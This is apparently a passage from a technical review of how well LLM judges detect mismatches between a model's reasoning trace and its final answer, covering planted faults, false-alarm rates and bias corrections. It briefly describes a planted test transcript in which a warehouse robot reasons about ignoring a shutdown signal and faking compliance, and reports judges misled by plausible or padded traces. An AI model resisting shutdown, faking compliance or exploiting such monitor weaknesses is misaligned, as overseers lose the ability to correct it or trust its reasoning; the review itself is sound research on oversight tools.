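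Translation could widen the gap between languages. The judge reads English translations, so it depends more on the translator's command of Korean than on its own. If a translation blurs the difference between two similar options or loses a negation, the judge may extract the wrong option. It may also fall back on its own knowledge when a passage is unclear. A native speaker checked 30 translations from Spanish for the researchers and found errors in two (6.7 per cent). That is higher than any model's inconsistency rate in Spanish, although many translation errors would not change a trace's conclusion. The researchers report no similar check for Korean.

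The judge also makes mistakes on translations that read well. One question, originally in Ukrainian, asked where population growth had been greatest. Options A and D both named Africa, but A said it had the lowest economic growth, while D said its growth was steady. The trace rejected A because of its claim about growth and settled on D. The judge marked both options as supported and extracted A, creating a false mismatch.

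To separate the effect of translation from that of reasoning, researchers could translate the English traces into Korean and back, then run the judge on them again. The reasoning would be the same, so any rise in the inconsistency rate would come from the translation or from the judge's difficulty in reading it.

### Hiding the question as well

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a study of models under pressure from users, also withholds the question from the judge, to make it harder for the judge to solve. A model answers a question and then faces eight challenges in turn, such as "Are you sure?", an appeal to expertise or a suggested wrong answer. After each round, the judge, Qwen3-32B, reads up to 6,000 characters of the reasoning trace, which is separate from the final answer. The judge is told which letters are permitted but not which is correct, and it replies with the letter that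 the reasoning reaches, or N if there is no clear conclusion.

The study's main measure covers questions that a model first answered correctly and later got wrong. It records whether the trace still reached the right option in the round with the first wrong answer, called the first flip. In one case, about where tonsillar tissue is found, the user asked only "Are you sure?" The trace again reached C as the correct answer, but the model answered D.

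The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. MT-Consistency is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Questions | Thinking | First flips | Trace still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 67 | 34 (50.7%) |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 179 | 23 (12.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (14.6%) |

With thinking on, the trace was still right in about half of first flips. The samples are small, with 95 per cent intervals of 39 to 62 per cent on MT-Consistency and 35 to 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro. For another model, gpt-oss-20b, the trace was still right in 12 of 14 first flips on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro.

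On MT-Consistency, turning thinking on raised the number of flips with a right trace only from 23 to 34, but cut the other flips, in which the trace no longer clearly reached the right answer, from 156 to 33. The percentage of flips with a right trace therefore rose mostly because thinking prevented the other flips. The paper takes the contrast between the two modes as evidence that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but these counts suggest a more modest reading.

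As a check on the first judge, GPT-4o read 260 of the same traces with the same prompt. In 100 of them, the first judge had found a right conclusion followed by a wrong answer. GPT-4o extracted the same letter in 86 of these, replied N in 13 and chose a different letter in 1. When both the trace and the answer were right, it never replied N. Traces that conflict with their answers therefore seem less clear than others. Counting only cases where both judges extracted the right letter would lower the share from about half to 43 or 44 per cent, if first flips resemble the sample.

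This is a much better test than the 24-case check of the multilingual judge, but it compares two models and includes no human readers. Both judges also saw the same shortened text. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, where the model changed its conclusion, both would report the earlier conclusion, and the resulting mismatch with the answer would be false.

A different experiment also supports the judge's reading. The researchers measured which letter Qwen3-32B favoured immediately after its trace. In 80 cases where the trace was right but the answer in the full reply was wrong, the model favoured the correct letter 84 per cent of the time.

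### What each design can read

The two designs suit different traces. A reader with the question and the options can work out that "16:15" means B, or that ruling out three options supports the fourth. A reader with only the trace and the option letters needs the trace to state the chosen letter, so if the trace ends at "16:15", the correct reply is N, even though the reasoning may be sound.

A checker that sees the options but not the question may still solve the problem itself. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that answer from the options alone, sometimes by inferring the missing question. The trace can also reveal the question, since models often restate the problem before working on it.

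### Early conclusions and open-ended answers

Both designs remove the final answer, but the trace may have already stated it several times. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace typically proposes many answers before the final one. These candidate answers tend to appear sooner on easy tasks. In *First Try Matters* (2025), the first one appeared much earlier in traces for an easier set of mathematics problems than in traces for harder ones. A reader can copy one of these answers without reading the steps around it, so the check may compare that answer with the final one without testing whether the reasoning supports it.

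Pal and colleagues therefore had a model delete every sentence that stated an answer or conclusion, leaving only what their prompt calls hints. This tests the steps more directly, but the reader has to complete the argument. In the train example, the reader might get "an hour after 14:40 is 15:40" and have to add the last 35 minutes itself, which a capable reader could do even if the trace contributed nothing.

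Traces that discuss several answers cause the opposite problem, because the reader has to decide which one the trace settled on. This is common when a user has suggested a wrong option. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* tried to repair mismatches by regenerating each answer to agree with the letter the judge had extracted. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, this spoiled more answers than it corrected. The paper attributes this to the traces containing the user's option as well as the right one.

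In arithmetic there is less to hide, because the answer is usually the last number in the working. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trace was still right in only 8 of 25 first flips.

The procedure loses most of its advantage when the answer is open-ended, such as a page of advice, because whoever compares the answer with the reader's summary has to see it. Hiding the answer also doesn't help find considerations that the trace raises and the answer omits, since that requires reading both texts.

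Like any check of the text alone, this method can't show that the reasoning produced the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer was the same every time.

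## Tests with planted mismatches and what the scores imply

To measure a checker's mistakes, researchers need cases where they know the right verdict. Natural mismatches are hard to collect because they are rare. If 2 per cent of traces contain one, a researcher who wants 50 examples has to read about 2,500 traces. Many researchers therefore plant mismatches by introducing one fault into a sound trace, then see whether the checker finds it.

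### Four ways to damage a solution

The sound trace for the train question reaches 16:15 via 15:40 and answers B. A researcher could change only the answer, from B to C, change only 15:40 to 15:50, or delete the end of the working and keep the answer. The researcher could also replace 16:15 with 16:25 throughout and answer C, so that the trace and the answer agree on the wrong time.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, made all four kinds of change to 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made the edits, and each wrong number was close to the one it replaced. Three judges decided whether to accept the reasoning in each version. One judge, the 8-billion-parameter R1-distill, is the usual judge for CoT-Pass@k, a measure that counts a correct solution only if a judge approves its reasoning.

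The table gives the percentage of solutions each judge accepted. The last column adds the verdict that a consistency checker should give.

| Change | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill | Right verdict on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 | Pass |
| One number in the middle of the trace | 93 | 98 | 92 | Depends on whether the checker's job includes the steps |
| Only the final answer | 18 | 34 | 71 | Flag |
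| The answer's value everywhere | 25 | 54 | 62 | Pass, if the job is to compare conclusions |

Deleting the last quarter of the trace lowered acceptance by only 8, 6 and 3 points.

The judges were asked to assess the reasoning, but changing only the final answer also tests directly whether they notice mismatches, because the trace then supports one number and the answer gives another. V4-Flash missed 18 per cent of these mismatches and R1-distill missed 71 per cent. Changing a number in the middle of the trace to a wrong one had no measurable effect on any judge. That result is harder to interpret, because the traces can be very long and the researchers did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number.

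Taşaltı and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that agreement between trace and answer dominated the verdicts of V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. Making the trace agree with the wrong answer raised acceptance by 7 points for V4-Flash and 20 for Qwen3.6, but left it 68 and 44 points below the rate for undamaged solutions. The judges may have detected that the new value no longer followed from the working. They may also have solved the problem themselves and rejected the wrong answer, in which case their results on changed answers overstate how well they compare an answer with a trace.

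Planting the opposite fault would help separate these explanations. The researcher would take a trace that reaches a wrong answer and replace that answer with the right one, creating a mismatch like the one in which a model described a single curtain but correctly answered two. A checker that grades the answer rather than its consistency with the reasoning would pass it.

### Planted faults and natural ones

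When researchers plant a fault, they know exactly what is wrong and where. But the test is useful only if checkers find natural faults about as easily as planted ones, and they may not.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted errors with natural ones in a system that answers questions by writing database queries. The system withholds answers based on a score built from fixed rules and a language-model judge. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld every answer with an error that a fixed rule covered, and 70 to 90 per cent of those where detection depended on the judge. It withheld only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers it produced by itself. The results for planted errors also overstate how well the score detects them, because the system had already withheld between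 a third and two-fifths of the same answers before the errors were planted.

Part of the reason may be that people plant faults they can describe in advance, while natural errors include kinds that nobody thought of. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction in Language Models* (2025) measured how much artificial and natural errors overlap in multiplication. The researchers took 100 traces with natural calculation errors, cut each one just before its first wrong step, and generated 10,000 artificial errors for that point. Nearly all the natural errors appeared among the artificial ones. This comparison works for arithmetic because two errors are the same if the numbers match, but reasoning in prose can go wrong in too many ways for exact matching.

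Natural cases pose a different problem because human readers miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two annotators separately read 80 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. If a checker flags a real defect that the annotators missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. A good validation therefore needs both planted and natural cases, scored separately.

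### Santano's 60 transcripts

Santano validated the consistency scanner on 60 transcripts that DeepSeek V4 Pro generated on InstrumentalEval, a set of open-ended tests for behaviour such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Fifteen were consistent and unmodified, and Santano selected them for richness and clarity. Santano made inconsistent transcripts by editing either the reasoning or the answer of a real one.

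Some of the planted faults are blatant. In one transcript, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal and perhaps fake compliance, but the edited answer ends "I accept the shutdown command." In another, the original reasoning was missing, so Santano added a single sentence restating the model's role as a conference organiser, while the answer is a detailed plan with eight parts. Natural cases can be much less clear, like the one in which Gemini seemed to change its mind about a build file.

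Santano tried three models as the judge, all with the same prompt.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The choice of model changed recall by 32 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return its verdict in the required format, which may account for some of its low recall.

Opus's recall varied widely between the types of inconsistency in Santano's scheme. It was 0.83 for perfunctory reasoning, 0.80 for absent reasoning, 0.75 for reversals, 0.62 for abandonment, 0.50 for confusion and zero for contradictory reasoning. There were only five contradictory transcripts, and a scanner that correctly labels 45 per cent of such cases would get all five wrong one time in 20. Santano suggests that contradiction is a matter of degree, or that these examples were too subtle.

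Some of the published figures conflict. The benchmark has seven reversals, and no whole number out of seven gives a recall of 0.75, though six out of eight would. The overall recall of 0.71 implies that the scanner missed nine or ten inconsistent transcripts. But it labelled all 15 consistent transcripts correctly, with a precision of 0.94 for that label, so it labelled only one inconsistent transcript as consistent. Most likely, it flagged many of the others under the wrong type. If so, it flagged more than 71 per cent of the inconsistent transcripts, and the zero for contradictory reasoning may mean only that it used a different label.

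The scores may also be too high because of tuning. Santano describes many rounds of improving the scanner with Haiku before switching to Opus, which was chosen because it classified better. Santano reports no separate set of transcripts for the final test. If the prompt was changed in response to mistakes on these 60 transcripts, the final scores partly measure how well the prompt fits them. The effect may be modest, since the tuning was for a different model.

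Inspect Scout, the software behind the scanner, has tools that could prevent this. Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains how to compare a scanner's results with known answers during development. Researchers can also label each case with its split, according to Meridian Labs, so they can tune the prompt on one group of cases and test it on another.

### How much of the natural rate could be false alarms

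Fifteen sound cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 18 per cent of sound cases would still pass 15 in a row about one time in 20, so at 95 per cent confidence we can rule out only false-alarm rates above 18 per cent. Clear, detailed transcripts are also probably the easiest to recognise as consistent.

Santano then ran the scanner on natural transcripts from three models and found inconsistency rates of 0 to 26 per cent. The zeros come from an evaluation with one transcript per model. On MORU, a set of open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. Rates were mostly higher on SAD, a multiple-choice test of what models know about themselves and their situation. The highest was 26 per cent, for Gemini on questions about stages of development. DeepSeek's rates on the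 three parts of SAD were 12, 15 and 17 per cent.

Only the 26 per cent figure exceeds the worst-case false-alarm rate of 18 per cent, so false alarms alone could in principle produce all the others.

The MORU results show that the worst case doesn't apply everywhere. If the scanner flags one transcript in 100, its false-alarm rate on transcripts of that kind is almost certainly below 5 per cent. But SAD's multiple-choice questions don't resemble the benchmark as MORU's open-ended ones do, so the scanner's false-alarm rate is least certain on SAD, where most of the high inconsistency rates occur.

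Santano treats the reported rates for types with low recall as lower bounds on the true rates. But while missed cases lower a reported rate, false alarms raise it, so it could be either too low or too high.

### One illogical step in 450 solutions

Mittal and Arike measured false alarms on far more cases. They started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. The median solution had 13 steps. In one test, they deleted steps. In another, they tested whether judges notice a faulty step by having a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps.

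The judges had two tasks. In the first, they received one step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, they were given the whole solution and either identified the faulty step or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the undamaged solutions to measure false alarms. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Judge | Single step: recall | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: recall | Whole solution: false alarms | Named the exact step |
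|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 49.3 | 55.8 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 40.4 | 68.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest recall on single steps, but it raised almost three times as many false alarms as the others. Its balanced accuracy was the lowest of the three at 0.83, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.91 for o4-mini.

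When checking whole solutions, the judges flagged 40 to 55 per cent of the sound ones, and balanced accuracy fell to between 0.67 and 0.77. Recall stayed high partly because it counts any flag, even one on the wrong step. A judge that flags 40 per cent of sound solutions will also flag many damaged ones for reasons unrelated to the planted fault. The share of exact matches is better evidence that the judge found that fault. When the judges flagged a damaged solution, the step they named was within two steps of the fault 76 to 81 per cent of the time, and they tended to name a step too early.

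False alarms are more likely on whole solutions because there are more steps to flag wrongly. If o4-mini assessed 13 steps separately, with a 10.4 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, it would flag about 76 per cent of sound solutions. Its actual rate of 40.4 per cent was well below that, but about four times its rate on single steps. Some of these flags may be correct, if the annotators overlooked real gaps.

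Recall also depended on the kind of fault. More than half of the planted faults (247 of 450) changed only a number or an operator, such as by turning a plus sign into a minus. In the single-step task, o4-mini caught 93 to 95 per cent of these, but only 81 per cent of the 37 that reworded the step more heavily. The faulty steps it missed had fewer mathematical symbols on average, so its recall may be lower on ordinary prose, such as transcripts from safety evaluations.

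Mittal and Arike's results look very different from those of Taşaltı and colleagues, whose judges didn't react at all to a wrong number in the middle of a trace. The two studies used different judges, and the traces in the later one were probably much longer. The instructions also differed, and a judge asked to name the first faulty step may be more likely to find one than a judge asked to accept or reject the whole solution. Taşaltı and colleagues' judges missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms, rejecting only 2 to 10 per cent of undamaged solutions.

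Mittal and Arike's judges gave generous completeness scores to solutions with missing steps. Those scores had a correlation of at most 0.33 with the reference scores, so they are a poor guide even to which solutions have more steps missing.

### Why most flags can be wrong

o4-mini's results on single steps look good, with a recall of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.104. Suppose a consistency checker has the same error rates and reads 1,000 natural traces, of which 5 per cent are mismatches. It catches 46 of the 50 mismatches. It also flags about 99 of the 950 sound traces. In total it flags 14.5 per cent of the traces, almost three times the true rate, and only 32 per cent of its flags are right.

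The table shows the results for other true rates.

| True share of mismatches | Share flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2% | 8% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 32% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 69% |
| 50% | 51.2% | 90% |

Benchmarks with planted faults often contain about as many faulty cases as sound ones, as in the last row. Precision on such a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in an audit. Santano's precision of 0.96, for example, comes from a benchmark in which more than half of the transcripts are inconsistent. That is consistent with one false alarm among roughly 25 sound or inapplicable transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. With that rate and a recall of 0.71, precision would be only 0.48 if 5 per cent of transcripts were inconsistent.

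Auditors can measure precision on natural data by reading a sample of the flagged traces. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with 5 per cent mismatches, the checker passes 855 traces and only four of them are mismatches, so an auditor would have to read more than 200 passed traces for each mismatch found. This is a strong practical reason to estimate recall with planted faults, even though they are artificial.

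### Correcting the reported rate

If the recall and the false-alarm rate are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The share flagged is the false-alarm rate plus the true rate times the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the example, this is (0.1448 − 0.104) ÷ (0.92 − 0.104) = 0.05, the true rate. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model judges. The correction estimates only the overall rate and can't identify which flags are wrong.

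Researchers have only estimates of recall and the false-alarm rate, and when mismatches are rare, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected mismatch rate. Mittal and Arike measured a false-alarm rate of 10.4 per cent on 450 steps, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7.9 to 13.6 per cent. With 14.5 per cent of traces flagged, the corrected rate could be from about 1 to 8 per cent, even if the recall estimate is exactly right.

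The correction can also give impossible results. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative whenever the share flagged is below the assumed false-alarm rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended items that may not exist in the catalogue. For one dataset, the researchers had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the two error rates, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

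The correction is also less reliable when recall is close to the false-alarm rate. It divides by the difference between them, so a small difference magnifies every error, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. For GPT-4.1 on whole solutions, the difference is 0.344, so an error of one point in the share flagged becomes an error of almost three points in the corrected rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the assumption that recall is higher than the false-alarm rate. Taşaltı and colleagues' judges do not clearly meet this assumption for wrong numbers in the middle of a trace, because they flagged damaged and undamaged solutions about equally often.

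The correction also assumes that the error rates from the test apply to the new data. An auditor who applied o4-mini's figures for whole solutions to the same 14.5 per cent would calculate a true rate of minus 48 per cent, which is obviously wrong. A smaller difference between test and audit could go unnoticed. Suppose the checker catches natural mismatches only half as often as planted ones, so its real recall is 0.46. The true rate would then be 11.5 per cent, more than double the corrected figure of 5 per cent.

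In an extreme case described by Zhang and colleagues, an automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. The formula gives this gate zero at best. The gate missed the defects because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the language-model judge's verdicts. In other conversations with the same agent, the judge noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 cases, and the gate failed none of them.

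The correction is still better than reporting the share flagged, if used carefully. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs before applying it to 65,704 pairs. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly resampled papers and error rates, so the final interval included the uncertainty in both.

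### Different checkers, different rates

The correction needs a definition of the true rate, and two checkers may apply different definitions. Young (2026) shows how much the difference can matter for a related question, whether a trace acknowledges a hint.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 traces in which one of 12 open models had changed its answer to match a misleading hint. Three classifiers then decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer:

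| Classifier | How it decides | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Searches for 38 patterns, such as a mention of what the professor suggested | 74.4% |
| Patterns plus a panel | Sends traces without a match to three language models, which vote | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The largest disagreements were over hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3 per cent of these traces as acknowledging the hint and Sonnet 53.9 per cent, with a kappa of only 0.06. The panel method alone found an acknowledgement in 883 traces, and Sonnet alone in 2. A typical disputed trace mentions that the professor suggested B, then presents B as the result of independent analysis. The text patterns count the mention as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't treat it as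 a reason for the answer.

The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the panel method but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Young notes that the text patterns and Sonnet gave the closest totals, less than five points apart. But they differed by 43 points on hints about someone's opinion, and an opposite difference on another type of hint partly offset this. Young had no human labels and so couldn't determine which classifier is most accurate. The classifiers also disagree partly about what counts as an acknowledgement.

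Some consistency checkers flag thin reasoning, while others only compare conclusions. Two audits that use different checkers could therefore report very different mismatch rates for the same transcripts, even if each checker correctly applies its own definition of a mismatch.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reran its judge, GPT-5-mini, on 200 cases. The judge gave the same verdict on whether the conclusion followed in 89.5 per cent of them (kappa 0.71). It reversed its verdict on 15 of the 52 conclusions it had first judged to follow (29 per cent), but on only 6 of the 148 it had first judged not to follow (4 per cent).

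Every trace in the sample ended in a wrong answer, so none could be sound, meaning that it had both true premises and a valid conclusion. GPT-5-mini still classified five traces as sound in the first run, and it repeated the mistake on two of them in the rerun.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a more systematic example among 21 language-model judges, which had to choose the better of two responses. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges that took the relevant tests, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest bias towards one position, choosing the response there about 69 per cent of the time, although each response appeared in both positions equally often. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable, so high repeatability does not show that a judge can identify the better response.

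Norman and colleagues also found that the ranking of judges changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a benchmark of agreement with human preferences but near the bottom on one with objectively correct answers. Good results on general judging tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model can check consistency.

A consistency checker reads one trace and one answer, so it has no pair of responses to swap. A comparable test would swap the letters of two options everywhere in the question, trace and answer, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

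### A validation checklist

1. Define a mismatch, including how to treat thin or missing reasoning, and publish the full prompt.
2. Tune the prompt and choose the model on one set of cases, then report results on another.
3. Plant several kinds of fault and report recall for each. Include right answers swapped into traces that reach wrong ones, and hide the trace in some runs to see whether the answer alone gives the fault away.
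4. Measure false alarms on sound traces from the same models and tasks as the audit. About 60 with no false alarms are enough to show a rate below 5 per cent.
5. Have at least two people read a random sample of natural flags and passes without seeing the checker's verdicts, and report how often they agree.
6. Report the raw share flagged and the corrected rate, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and false alarms.
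7. Run a second checker on the same traces and compare verdicts case by case.
8. Repeat some verdicts, and test whether irrelevant changes such as new option letters alter them.

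## How length and misleading reasoning change the verdict

A robust checker changes its verdict when the relation between reasoning and answer changes, but not when only the wording changes. The table gives an invented pair of traces for each case, using the train question. The answer is "16:15" in every trace.

| Requirement | Original trace | Changed trace | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore wording | "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:15." | "Start at 14:40. Sixty minutes later it is 15:40. The other 35 minutes bring us to 16:15." | Pass, then pass |
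| Notice a changed relation | "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:15." | "An hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes more makes 16:25." | Pass, then flag |

A test needs both kinds of pair, because a checker that passes everything would get full marks on rewording alone.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited the material given to seven judges that assessed whether claims go beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that mattered. The first figure is high partly because the researchers chose cut-offs that kept it above 90 per cent. The judges were worst at detecting added certainty. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21.0 per cent of verdicts, while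 extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5 per cent. A consistency checker might similarly miss the difference between "probably safe" in a trace's conclusion about a drug and "safe" in the answer, although the researchers did not test this.

To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of edit meant to add words without changing the claim. They dropped both because their annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed. Some of the early padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Anyone who lengthens a trace to test a checker should therefore have people confirm that the argument is still the same.

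*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that generates both kinds of test, by rewriting a response to reverse its correct label and, separately, by paraphrasing or reformatting it. The wording of the judge's own instructions also affects its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that, across 25 judges, a judge's verdicts agreed less often when the request was reworded than when it was repeated unchanged, on all four tasks.

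### Showing the judge the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how a model's reasoning trace affects a judge's view of the model's answer. The judge read the question and the answer, with or without the trace. It replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning first. The pass rate is the share of "certain" replies.

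The table shows results for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, and 35.6 per cent of them were correct. Each cell gives the percentage passed without the trace, then with it. The last two columns are derived from the published figures.

| Judge | All answers | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 → 93.6 | 57 → 91 | 76 → 99 |
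| GPT-4o | 51.8 → 56.8 | 32 → 38 | 87 → 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61.2 → 52.6 | 48 → 39 | 85 → 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.8 → 8.8 | 2 → 2 | 29 → 21 |

The trace made Qwen3-8B accept almost everything, so its verdicts became less informative. It accepted right answers 19 points more often than wrong ones without the trace, but only 8 points more often with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 became stricter with the trace, but it rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so it was hardly better at telling them apart.

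The stronger judges did much worse when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces. Seeing the trace raised the share of wrong answers they passed from 17 to 87 per cent for GPT-4o, from 18 to 94 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 12 to 63 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this explanation. Claude's results are hard to compare across the models that wrote the answers. Without traces, it passed 92 per cent of DeepSeek's right answers but only 29 per cent of Qwen3-32B's, so something other than the traces must have differed.

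Newer judges have the same weakness, though not all of them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations made 14 judges reject wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often on average. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The content of the explanation mattered much more than its presence. Judges accepted 10 per cent of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" when these came with an empty explanation, which gave no support for the answer, and 36 to 39 per cent when they came with a plausible one.

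All these judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, not whether it followed from the trace. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a model reasons that Toyota came to the United States in 1958 and answers 1958. The answer follows from the reasoning, although the reference answer is 1957. If nearly all the answers followed from their traces, a pass rate of 93.6 per cent would be about right for a consistency checker. Qwen3-8B may have been judging whether the answer fitted the reasoning instead of whether it was correct.

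The experiment therefore doesn't show that fluent reasoning hides mismatches. Testing that would require planted mismatches.

### Longer traces and irrelevant sentences

Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of general knowledge into each trace, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Despite the study's title, this was the closest they came to varying the length of the reasoning by itself. They then made the inserted sentences false step by step, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

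The table gives pass rates on Natural Questions when the sentences come at the start of the trace. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 44.8 per cent were correct.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Original trace | 91.0 | 48.6 | 24.4 |
| Trace with four true sentences | 61.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| One sentence false | 58.8 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
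| Two false | 51.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Three false | 52.2 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| All false | 47.6 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

Most of the effect came from true but irrelevant sentences. Adding them lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate by 30 points, and making them false lowered it by another 13.4 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1 per cent of the answers when the true sentences were included, although nearly half the answers were correct. The last two rows may be in the wrong order, because the printed text labelled "three" has four false sentences and the text labelled "all" has three.

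The position of the true sentences also mattered. When they came at the end of the trace instead of the start, Qwen3-8B passed 86.0 per cent and GPT-4o passed 39.2 per cent.

This is a failure to ignore irrelevant changes. A remark about the Earth's orbit doesn't affect whether an answer is correct or whether it follows from the rest of the trace. If consistency checkers react in the same way, they will wrongly flag traces that contain off-topic remarks.

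The results also count against the prediction that checkers favour long traces, because the longer traces did worse. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges, covering about 541,000 judgements, that found almost no preference for longer responses. Neither result settles whether consistency checkers favour length, because the four off-topic sentences made the traces strange as well as longer, and the audit measured preferences between responses rather than verdicts on single traces. A better test would lengthen traces using only relevant material.

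### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models recognise bad explanations they wrote themselves. In the "right for the wrong reason" test, a model gives a correct answer with a deliberately faulty explanation and must not hint at the fault. The model then receives the question and its response in a new prompt, and judges whether the answer is correct but the reasoning is incorrect or misleading.

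| Model | Faulty explanations detected (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 |
| Mistral Large | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 47 |
| All | 79 |

This is a poor ranking of checkers. Each model judged explanations it had written itself, so GPT-4o may have done well because its faults were obvious, and GPT-5 badly because its faults were subtle. A model may also have written a sound explanation when asked for a faulty one, then been marked wrong for correctly finding no fault. The researchers checked whether outputs followed the format, but not whether the explanations were wrong. The expected reply was always "yes", so the test can't measure false alarms.

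Only some of the faulty explanations would be mismatches. The prompt's example is a mismatch because it explains that 2 + 2 = 4 by saying that adding two and two gives five. An explanation that uses a false formula but reaches the stated answer would be wrong but still consistent. The test therefore measures whether models notice bad reasoning, which only partly overlaps with noticing mismatches.

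Models did worse when the explanation was incomplete. They recognised only 46 per cent of these cases, about the same as guessing. But the test's definition of incomplete is doubtful. In the prompt's example, a model must pick the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12, and explains that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig count this as incomplete, although it rules out every other option.

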